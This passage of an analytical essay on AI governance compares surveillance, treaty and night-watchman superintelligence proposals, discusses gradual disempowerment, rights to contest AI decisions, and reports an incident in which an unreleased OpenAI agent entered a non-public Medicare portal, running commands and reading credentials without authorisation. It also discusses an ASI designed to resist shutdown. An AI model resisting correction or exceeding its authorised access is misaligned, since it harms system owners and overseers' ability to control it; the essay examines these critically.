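The last row of the table uses the five degrees of say and concerns ordinary people, not their governments.

| Question | Preventive policing | Draft treaty | Statement | Night watchman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it forbid? | Acts that could devastate civilisation | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Invasions, mass attacks, unsafe rival ASIs and some other acts |
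| Who enforces it? | Police everywhere, backed by global governance | Member states, by force in the last resort | Left open | The ASI |
| What must it observe? | Potentially everyone, all the time | AI chips, training runs and researchers | Left open | Enough of the world to foresee large attacks |
| Who interprets it? | Left open | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Left open | A panel of people, real or simulated |
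| Who can amend or end it? | Left open | The United States and China together | Scientists and the public must both accept lifting the ban | The major powers, by consensus |
| What say do people have? | None guaranteed | Some information, and a channel for researchers' requests | Possibly a share in the decision to lift the ban | None guaranteed |

### Policing a vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which do good, and grey ones, which do some good and some harm. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. In his best-known example, anyone can build a nuclear bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 8,000 people, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

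Bostrom therefore imagines policing that watches everybody through a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones worn around the neck. Software interprets the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send a drone. The system blurs intimate images, and both people and software watch the officers for abuse. Every country would need this policing, since a bomb-maker could work wherever it was missing. States might also want to use a dangerous invention themselves, so he adds global governance strong enough to restrain them. This could come from a world government, one dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation.

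Bostrom considers the tags as a way to stabilise a world that had drawn a black ball. He does not recommend distributing them now, and he warns that such a system would risk "turnkey totalitarianism". He does not specify how the system would be governed, so citizens could have any of the five degrees of say over it. A democracy could adopt the tags by referendum and vote every year on whether to keep them. But the people campaigning against the tags would be wearing them, and so would everyone they met. Lovett and Pettit hold that citizens control a strong state partly because they are ready to resist it together, and a system that could watch every meeting would make resistance much harder to organise.

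### A treaty under two governments

Scher and colleagues propose much less monitoring. Their draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. People could keep using existing AI models.

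The draft also bans research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. States could not fund, publish or teach it, and American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and monitor their workplaces. Scher and colleagues dislike this part but think the treaty would fail without it. Better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to less than one chip within three years to stay equally strict, and inspectors would end up monitoring home computers.

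An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the treaty. Both would have to agree to any policy, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that ran the inspections. Other states could suggest amendments, which the Council could ignore, and would attend a review conference every three years. Among the five degrees, this counts as being consulted. The two governments, which rule about a fifth of humanity, could rewrite the treaty for everyone, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out.

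A state that thought another was breaking the rules could demand an explanation within five days and then take the matter to the Council. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself or an inspection of its own territory. Any state could leave with a year's notice if it gave up or permanently disabled its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence.

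Among individuals, whistleblowers would gain the most from the draft, which provides for protection from retaliation and offers of asylum. Researchers could ask the technical body where the line between permitted and prohibited work lies and request changes to it. The body would have to answer their questions but could refuse the changes. A state that used force would have to publish its reasons, after a delay if security required one. In countries with independent courts, people might challenge the national laws that carry out the treaty. But a hospital that thought the worldwide threshold was too low would have no tribunal to hear its complaint.

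Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, but they expect a greater danger without the treaty. They think a private company would then probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong reason to prefer the treaty to an unrestrained race, but it does not explain why two governments alone should control the amendments. The draft gives two practical reasons for that. A small council can react quickly, and neither the United States nor China would join a treaty that others could turn against it. That makes American and Chinese consent necessary for any change, but the treaty could also require more, such as the approval of most other members.

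### A ban that the public can keep

The Statement on Superintelligence calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met: broad scientific consensus that it will be developed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, as saying that this is not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. More than 50,000 people had signed by late 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

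The Statement gives the public more power than any of the other three proposals. Its organisers object in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent". A signatory argues in *The perpetual technological cage* that unless superintelligence has global consent, everyone will share its risks but not its benefits. If governments took the condition of public consent literally, a sceptical public could keep the ban in place even if every company and president wanted it lifted.

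But the public could only block the lifting of the ban. Governments could impose it without asking anyone, and a public that later wanted superintelligence could not end the ban while scientists disagreed. The Statement also doesn't specify which public must agree or how its agreement would be established. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that the organisers' own polling found 64% support for the Statement's position and 5% for the status quo. If officials commissioned another poll in ten years and decided for themselves what it meant, they would be consulting people without giving them a share in the decision. A binding referendum would give them that share, but a referendum in one country would leave out most of the people at risk.

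The Statement is a single sentence of thirty words and cannot settle such matters. Scher and colleagues cite it and offer their draft treaty as an example of what its prohibition could look like. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include a consensus on alignment methods, strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored development project, but do not include public approval.

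### The night watchman's job

The night-watchman post describes a world where the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and war looks possible. Researchers have more or less learned to make AI systems do what their designers intend, but the leading powers do not trust one another. They agree to build one superintelligence to keep the peace. The name "night-watchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which protects people from violence and theft and does little else.

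The watchman would leave ordinary crime to national police and act against invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first announce that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy the Russian weapons without injuring anyone. The author accepts that the founding powers might have to make exceptions to get everyone to agree, perhaps even allowing a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

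To do this job, the watchman would have to observe the world closely enough to see an attack coming. A few people making a virus are harder to see than an army on a border. The author believes unintrusive surveillance could find them, but calls this a guess. The watchman would also have to prevent anyone from building an ASI that could defeat it, either by stopping such training runs or by inspecting the new systems to make sure they would not interfere with its work. It would keep improving itself so that other systems could safely become more capable too, and it might earn money in the world economy to pay for this.

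The watchman's mandate is broader than its name suggests. It would stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early, because the governments making those claims could not speak for future generations. It would prevent other forms of lock-in, such as permanent AI-enforced dictatorship. It would also police underhand tactics in negotiations between states, so it would have to judge what counts as fair bargaining, which is a question about justice more than survival. Several readers objected to these additions in the comments, and one thought that no major power would agree to give up either invasion as a last resort or the hard bargaining that most diplomacy involves.

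The watchman would also resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals, except by procedures the founders had agreed in advance. Without this rule, an aggressor could begin a war by disabling the watchman. The post suggests that amending or retiring it should require a consensus of the major powers, and that the rule should not name them, since the United States and China may not always be important. This gives a few governments the highest degree of say, but only when they all agree. If there were five, each with an independent 50% chance of supporting a change, about 3% of proposals would succeed. Everyone else would depend on one of these governments to speak for them.

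The author compares the founding agreement to the American constitution, whose framers found compromises even on the slave trade. Enslaved people had no part in that compromise, which prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves until 1808. Another problem with the comparison bears on resistance to shutdown. The earlier Articles of Confederation could be changed only with the consent of all thirteen states, but the framers declared that nine would be enough for the new constitution. A night watchman set to enforce the Articles would have stopped them. People have often escaped bad founding agreements by breaking their rules, which the watchman would prevent.

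### Is a simulated panel participation?

Any mandate will be unclear in places. One commenter asks what the watchman should do if China sends police officers instead of soldiers to arrest people in Taiwan. The post suggests that a group of people, with or without AI assistance, could settle such questions the way courts do. Alternatively, the watchman could simulate a chosen panel of people and do what they would agree on, or work out what bargain the world powers would strike if each had influence in proportion to its power.

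Suppose the police officers are already at sea. The watchman simulates 101 people from around the world, gives them the evidence, lets them argue for weeks of simulated time, and follows the majority. In some ways this would be better than a real panel. Nobody could bribe or threaten the members, and the decision would come in time. The watchman could also repeat the simulation with thousands of different panels to check whether the result depended on whom it chose.

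But none of the 101 people would have taken part in the decision, and they might not even know about it. If a husband always voted as his wife would have, she would still not have had a vote. The panel offers at most what Chung and Schiff call hypothetical consent, and it ranks below consultation because consultation involves asking people.

The difference between a real panel and a simulated one would matter most when the two disagreed. If the real panel could then overrule the simulated one, the simulation would be a forecast, which could be very useful in an emergency, and the real members would participate. If the simulated decision stood, the real people would have no say, however carefully the watchman had studied them. Real panel members can also do things that nobody asked of them, such as refusing to answer a badly framed question, changing their minds after talking to a neighbour,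 or telling a newspaper that something is wrong.

Accuracy would also be a problem, mostly on close votes, which are the ones that need a panel. Suppose 52 of the 101 real people would vote yes and 49 would vote no, and the watchman predicts each vote with 95% accuracy. If its errors are independent, the simulated panel will reach the wrong result about one time in four. It would almost never be wrong about a vote of 90 to 11.

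The people living under the watchman's rule would have had no part in the decision, even if a simulation detailed enough to deliberate were itself a person, as a philosopher might argue. The simulated people would be participating, but the watchman would have created them and could delete them.

### What the commenters feared

The most general objection is that the night-watchman post describes a transfer of power that nobody could reverse. One commenter calls a worldwide monopoly on violence "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism". Another sees the plan as mass disempowerment and lock-in, whatever its author intends, and doubts that a machine could be in charge of the world and still leave people alone in the ways that matter. The author anticipates this objection, saying that the watchman would have a limited role and would not decide how to use the resources of the universe. Those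 limits would leave many decisions to people, but would not give them control over the watchman.

Other commenters question whether the watchman would do its job. The plan assumes that researchers have solved alignment, but one reader thinks controlling an ASI may be at least as hard as stopping teenagers from drinking. Another points to experiments in which training an AI model on a narrow task changed its behaviour far beyond that task, and expects a watchman to have values of its own beyond keeping the peace, which would make it hard to trust to be politically neutral.

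One commenter suggests that surveillance by an AI investigator could be less intrusive than surveillance by a human. The AI could search for bioweapons, report only on those, and then have its memory erased, so that it could not gossip or blackmail anyone. Someone else replies that people would have no reason to believe the searches were only for bioweapons, and that even if they were at first, officials would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

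The post suggests some variations that might help. Separate AI systems could guard against different dangers, or form three branches that separately decide, verify and act. An American and a Chinese watchman could oversee each other. A commenter prefers watchmen with separate territories, so that people could move to the one they liked best. These arrangements would limit the damage from a faulty or captured system, and free movement would let people leave if another territory would take them. But checks between AIs would not by themselves make the system accountable to the public.

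### If losing self-government is a catastrophe

Defenders of a narrow regime can reasonably reply that self-government need not be added to the regime's purposes, because the definition of catastrophic harm already covers its permanent loss. The definition includes any permanent loss of humanity's options, and the power of people to govern themselves is one of the most important of these. A regime that must prevent every catastrophe would therefore have to stop the AI-enabled coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, and any AI system that tried to seize power for itself. Its mandate would also forbid the regime itself to rule forever.

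The argument does not fit every proposal. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade, so a tyranny that kept its subjects alive and productive would not count. But the night watchman has an explicit duty to prevent AI-enforced dictatorship. If it performed that duty, a country that governed itself when the regime began could not permanently lose self-government to a small group with AI, a protection most people in history have not had.

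People would still have no say over the regime itself. Canadians were in a similar position in August 1914. They had run their own internal affairs since 1867, but Britain's declaration of war put Canada at war without a vote in the Canadian parliament. Canadians could decide how many soldiers to send, but not whether to enter a war in which about 60,000 of them would die. A people under a night watchman could likewise control its schools, taxes and courts while having no vote on what the watchman treated as a threat.

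The regime would also decide whether it had kept to its own mandate. If it concluded that a campaign to retire it was making war more likely, and suspended the amendment procedure for ten years, critics could argue that it had broken its mandate, but only the regime could enforce it. Hobbes's sovereign likewise had duties that its subjects could not enforce. Shue's argument applies here unchanged, because a guarantee against the regime cannot depend on the regime's goodwill.

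A duty to prevent the "permanent" loss of self-government would not rule out two centuries of guardianship if the guardians eventually gave up power. It would also do nothing for the hundreds of millions of people who have never had self-government, and it might make their position worse. By preventing invasions, the watchman would protect cruel governments as well as good ones, and one commenter asks who could intervene if a state brutally oppressed its own citizens.

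A broader mandate could solve some of these problems. The regime could treat any serious threat to self-government as a possible catastrophe, without waiting to see whether it was permanent. But it would then have to decide which elections were fair, which newspapers were free and which leaders were becoming too powerful. A body with that job would supervise politics everywhere, so the public would need more control over it.

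### Losing influence without a catastrophe

Self-government might also disappear without anyone taking it away. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they depend on human work. About 60% of American national income pays for labour, and a government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

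AI could weaken people's influence over both the economy and the state. If AI did most of the work, most income would no longer go to workers, who would have less to spend and could no longer strike effectively. A state that taxed the profits of AI companies would depend less on its citizens. This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that let AI decide faster. Young people would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI more necessary. AI companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and so become richer.

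People might remain comfortable as their incomes rise, perhaps through public payments, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

A regime that waits for a catastrophe might never act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent and no single defining event. If human influence fell by 3% a year, people would have about 22% of it left after fifty years and about 5% after a hundred. A night watchman would see no invasion, plague or coup, and voters might have approved many of the steps. One commenter on the night-watchman post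 lists gradual disempowerment among the catastrophes that could still happen under its protection, although peace might reduce the risk by making states compete less fiercely.

The draft treaty might do better here, even though it was written mainly out of fear of a sudden takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. A treaty that stopped the training of more capable models would interrupt that progress, though companies could go on replacing workers with existing models. The night watchman would instead keep raising the limit on how capable other systems could safely become, so the pressure to replace people would continue.

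Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and have no example of a modern society that stopped needing human work. Some evidence counts against their argument. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway's state receives a large income from oil, and the country remains a democracy. Yet pensioners live in societies that still depend on workers, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil. Several oil-rich monarchies that were undemocratic have remained so. Established political rights may therefore outlast the economic conditions that helped produce them, but nobody knows for how long.

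To try to prevent gradual disempowerment entirely, a security regime would have to control hiring, taxation, lobbying and much else, so it would no longer be narrow. Otherwise, people would have to resist disempowerment through ordinary politics, even as it reduced their political influence. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow it but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

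### Dynamism, stasis and the promise of a temporary regime

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, worries that much of the work on AI safety leans towards controlling the future from the centre. Her essay "In Search of a Dynamist Vision for Safe Superhuman AI" (2025) uses two terms from Virginia Postrel's book *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). Under *dynamism*, people are free to experiment, compete and criticise, and nobody directs the whole. Supporters of *stasis* want to control the future, either by preserving the past or by managing change centrally. Toner thinks AI safety work often favours stasis, but she recognises that AI systems beyond human control, or a few people with overwhelming power, could also end dynamism. She wants ways to make AI safer that leave room for decentralised trial and error.

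People who govern themselves need some dynamism to discover their mistakes, though dynamism is distinct from self-government, since a majority can vote to forbid an experiment. Under the draft treaty, a scientist who thought the training limit was needlessly low might have to do prohibited research to prove it. The technical body would run its own tests and could adjust the limit, but outsiders would have little evidence to challenge its conclusions.

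Supporters of these regimes reply that a temporary halt preserves choices that extinction would eliminate. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies made a related point in an open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development, so that the world would have "the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

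This reply works well for a halt. People who don't train a model this year can still train it in ten years, but they may be unable to withdraw a superintelligence once it exists. Waiting has drawbacks, especially for patients who die before AI finds a treatment, but it leaves the main decision to people who will know more. The reply works much less well for the night watchman plan, which begins by creating a superintelligence and telling it to resist shutdown.

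Even a halt is temporary only if someone can end it and wants to. The draft treaty has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues intend it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. The American and Chinese governments would decide when that was, and either could keep the restrictions in place because it liked the power they gave it. Retiring the night watchman would be even harder. A commenter points out that any negotiated exit depends on what happens if the talks fail. The watchman would have taken away war, which states used to have as a last resort. A major power that did well under the watchman could therefore veto every proposal to retire it, and the other powers could influence it only by offering or withholding things that the watchman still allowed them to trade.

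## Who can contest an AI system or a safety decision today?

Banks already use software to refuse loans. A refusal concerns one person, who knows about it and can point to the harm, and European law gives that person several ways to object. AI companies already decide which models are safe enough to release. Releasing a model, setting a risk threshold or pausing a training run concerns everyone, but most people may never hear of the decision, and hardly any law gives ordinary people a way to object to it.

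### What a right to contest contains

To contest the halted run, the company would have needed notice, reasons and a tribunal able to lift the halt. A person refused a loan needs the same three things, plus a remedy such as a new decision, a corrected record or compensation. The notice has to tell her that software played a part in the decision, and the reasons have to be specific enough for her to dispute.

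Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They would add this right to the system-wide measures, such as audits and impact assessments, that American proposals had mostly relied on. They compare existing ways of contesting decisions by private companies, and sort them by whether the law sets out detailed rules or only a general standard, and by whether it gives people only a procedure or also a substantive right to a certain result.

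Two of their cases, credit cards and data protection, show why the details of a right to contest matter. Under the American Fair Credit Billing Act, a customer has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card issuer must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and settle it within 90, and the customer does not have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain automated decisions, but it sets out no procedure for the challenge and no test for deciding it, so a company can design the procedure for challenging its own decisions.

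A detailed procedure can also go wrong. American copyright law lets copyright owners get material removed from a website by sending a notice. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) that platforms avoid liability by removing material promptly, so they remove too much. If companies find it cheapest to give in to every challenge, a right to contest can hurt people outside the dispute.

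Engineers can build an AI system to be easier or harder to challenge. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reviews research from 2016 to 2021 and identifies five features of a contestable system: safeguards against harmful behaviour, human control over decisions, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system. One possible safeguard is a second system, run by another organisation, that checks each decision, sends any disagreement to a person, and leaves a record for outsiders to examine. The review also lists six practices for developers, including open argument about the design and oversight by third parties.

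Alfrink and colleagues want people to be able to object while engineers are still designing a system, because the choice of data or model may settle thousands of later cases. They also draw on an argument that a "human in the loop" is not enough, because contestation requires an exchange of arguments about the particular case, and an employee who approves the software's recommendations all day hears from nobody affected by them. These ideas are promising, but a follow-up, *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), acknowledges that nobody had validated the framework and that it offered practitioners too little guidance.

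### One refused loan

Suppose Lena, a nurse in Hamburg, applies online for a €10,000 loan, and the bank's website rejects her application within a minute. A credit agency has confused her with another woman of the same name who did not pay her debts. Under the GDPR, she would challenge the decision roughly as follows.

1. *Notice.* Lena knows about the refusal. The bank must also tell her if it makes such decisions without human involvement.
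2. *Coverage.* Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation itself gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example. The bank might reply that the agency only supplied a score. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.
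3. *Reasons.* In February 2025 the same court held that a company must explain, in terms the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Handing over a formula is not enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator decides how much she may see.
4. *Review.* Article 22 permits fully automated decisions if a contract makes them necessary, if the person has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises them. In the case of a contract or consent, Lena can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own safeguards.
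5. *Remedy.* Lena shows that the debts are not hers, and the bank looks at her application again. If it won't, she can complain to the data protection authority or sue, and she can claim compensation for any damage. But she has no right to the loan, and the bank may still decide that she earns too little.

The EU's AI Act adds two rights. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This helps if a bank employee made the final decision, because Article 22 of the GDPR might then not apply. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't entitle the person to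 a particular result.

In 2026 a package of EU amendments known as the Omnibus postponed part of this scheme. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems in areas such as credit, employment and benefits from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those duties, so Lena could argue that it already applies. The bank could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect. Her rights under the GDPR do not depend on this dispute.

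Even a good individual right helps only the people who use it. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 500 people in a year and 25 of them object. Even if every objection succeeds, the other 475 remain wrongly refused unless the bank looks for the fault behind the errors. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* is more hopeful, noting that a single challenge can expose an error throughout a system. That happened in Australia, where the automated "Robodebt" scheme sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the software was averaging people's incomes, a rule Lazar says it "had no business applying".

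### Why power has to be open to view

Lena's rights apply only to decisions about her. She cannot use them if she fears that a company is about to release a model that could help criminals shut down her hospital's computers. For that, she needs an argument that people may demand reasons for decisions that do not single them out, which Lazar provides.

Lazar's argument concerns power used to *govern*, meaning to settle, implement and enforce an institution's norms. Private companies can govern in this sense, as a platform does when it decides what its users may say. Lazar holds that any such power is in tension with individual liberty, people's standing as equals and their collective control over their shared life. To be acceptable, it must serve a good enough purpose, follow proper procedures and be held by those with the right to govern, which comes from democratic authorisation. The procedures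 include limits on the power, rules that people can know in advance, and ways to challenge decisions and replace those who make them.

Lazar then argues that secret power cannot meet the standards for procedure and authority, however good its purpose. People cannot hold anyone to rules if they cannot tell whether the rules are being followed. Nor can they properly authorise something they know nothing about, or withdraw their authorisation if it goes wrong. He imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to act as litter constables and keeps no record of its choice. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter, the passer-by cannot tell the constable from an impostor. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority.

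Lazar's *publicity requirement* is that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether power is being used legitimately and by people with the right to use it. People need to know what rule the powerful applied and on what evidence, who was responsible, and who authorised them, but they don't need to understand every parameter of a model. They are owed this as members of the community, even if the decision did them no harm. The secret rule behind the halted training run fails the requirement, and on Lazar's argument the hospital and the protected public have a complaint as well as the engineers.

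He counts the risk of wrongful interference as a threat to liberty, much as Kramer does, and thinks we neither can nor should remove every possibility of interference. Because he does not rely on Pettit's theory of freedom, someone who rejected the argument about the kindly master could still accept the publicity requirement.

Lazar goes too far in claiming that people who cannot tell whether others are treating them as equals are not being treated as equals. An employee who cannot see her colleagues' pay may earn exactly what they earn. Secrecy still harms her, because she cannot check whether her pay is equal, complain if it isn't, or rely on it being equal. Critics of secret safety rules need only the weaker claim that secrecy harms people in this way.

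Lazar considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high. Most patients, for example, would choose a drug that works for unknown reasons over a less effective one that doctors understand. He replies that doctors can test the drug in controlled trials and usually want what their patients want. Neither condition holds reliably for a decision that a new model is safe to release. The developer gains from releasing it, and nobody can run a controlled trial of the release's effects on the whole world.

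Some things, such as the inspectorate's pathogen tests, may also have to stay secret. Lazar accepts this and suggests that the powerful explain themselves to elected representatives in a secure setting, as an army does. This makes the requirement much easier for a safety regime to meet, but representatives answer only to their own voters, so a briefing for the US Congress doesn't help Lena in Hamburg.

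Some safety decisions may not be acts of governing. An agency that sets a danger threshold for all developers is governing, and so is a company that decides what a chatbot used by millions will refuse to discuss. But a company that releases a risky product, like one that runs a chemical plant, exposes people to danger without making rules for them. People may still want a say over the plant, but their reason would be closer to Shue's argument about security than to Lazar's argument about authority.

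### Who has standing

If Lena wants to use the law against the release she fears, she needs *standing*, the right to bring a matter before a body that must deal with it. The table covers three laws and the voluntary accord the White House announced in September 2026.

| Rule | Who can demand reasons | Who can set off a review | Who can obtain a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The European Commission | The Commission, its scientific panel, and businesses that build on the model | The Commission can impose fines and restrict or recall a model; the company can go to court |
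| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The public can read the company's safety framework but cannot demand more | Employees and members of the public can report a serious incident to the state | The attorney general can seek penalties; employees can sue over retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | The public can read the company's safety plan; the state receives incident reports | State officials | The attorney general can seek penalties |
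| White House Accord | A committee of the company's own board | The company, its auditor and that committee | Nobody outside the company |

The European powers are the strongest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, require safety measures and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lena can write to the Commission, but the Act gives a formal right to complain about these models only to businesses that build on them. If the Commission ignored her, she could ask the European Ombudsman to investigate, but it can only make recommendations. To challenge a Commission decision addressed to someone else, she would normally have to show that it concerned her directly and individually, which is nearly impossible when the danger affects everybody.

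The Act also leaves companies a lot of discretion. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argues that it requires them to reduce serious risks without saying by how much or how to measure the reduction. The article also points out that the California and New York laws require disclosure but don't let regulators halt a release. California does allow members of the public to report a critical safety incident, so Lena could report one from Hamburg, but only after it had happened.

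It is no easier to bring a case in American courts. Plaintiffs must show a concrete injury of their own, and the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts usually will not review an agency's decision not to act. A Verfassungsblog page describes a general pattern in which courts deal with harm to individuals more than harm to groups or society, and businesses do not have to be as open as public authorities.

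A company can challenge a decision that stops it, as Anthropic did when it overturned its designation as a supply-chain risk, but people who think a regulator has been too lenient with a company can rarely bring a case. This difference is partly justified, because a halt takes something definite from an identifiable company, and if anyone could sue to stop a release, rivals and people with baseless complaints would do so. But it means that a cautious regulator faces legal pressure mostly from the companies it restricts. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes a right for affected groups to contest AI systems, which would partly correct this imbalance.

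### Auditors, evaluators and a secret framework

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord commits each company to four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

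The accord gives people outside the company no right to see the auditor's report, question it or ask for another, though the auditor might well catch a danger the company had missed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document is not a law and establishes neither a government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. The signatories say it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. The president also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they will work with consumers, religious organisations and companies, among others, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. For those groups, this could amount to being consulted, the second of the five degrees of say.

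Amodei went further in his September essay on pacing the frontier. He proposed *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work within an AI company, and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could learn of a risky decision before it took effect, which a court or a parliament seldom can. This could help the public if the evaluators were able to publish their objections or alert a regulator, because outsiders can't challenge a decision they don't know about. If the evaluators could only advise the company, they would be another internal safeguard that the company could remove.

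In 2025, California legislators debated two bills on the auditors and certifiers of AI systems, described here in their versions from that year. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report an auditor's misconduct. SB 813 would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would help the developer defend itself if someone sued over an injury. That protection would give developers a reason to submit to inspection, but it would make it harder for injured people to obtain a remedy.

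Outsiders know even less about the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models, which Protect Democracy sued to obtain. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, describes what reporters learned about it after leading AI companies met officials at the White House in August. A developer can voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The rules reportedly cover closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, but a source told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined either condition. Under a June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a test that may be classified.

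Twenty-eight organisations objected in a letter of 9 September, which the AI policy nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation published and signed (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but asked for the standards, requirements and structure, and said that Congress needed full access in order to legislate. They also warned that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. Everyone the rule was supposed to protect had to rely on leaks to learn what the people in the room already knew. The letter's requests are close to what Lazar's argument would require.

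### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an AI agent got into a non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI had been training and testing the unreleased model behind the agent, and had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin disease in communities in the state of Victoria. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that when the agent had trouble finding the figures, it acted without authorisation, running commands, reading internal files and credentials, and saving files on the system. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached medical records or data about individual patients.

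| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| August | OpenAI discovers the access while reviewing earlier training incidents | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a publicly listed address | Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the breach | The public |
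| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answers questions from a parliamentary committee in Sydney | The public, in more detail |

Twelve weeks passed between the access and the e-mail. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this had been a mistake. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's e-mail. OpenAI's agents had accessed at least five federal and state government websites, and the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

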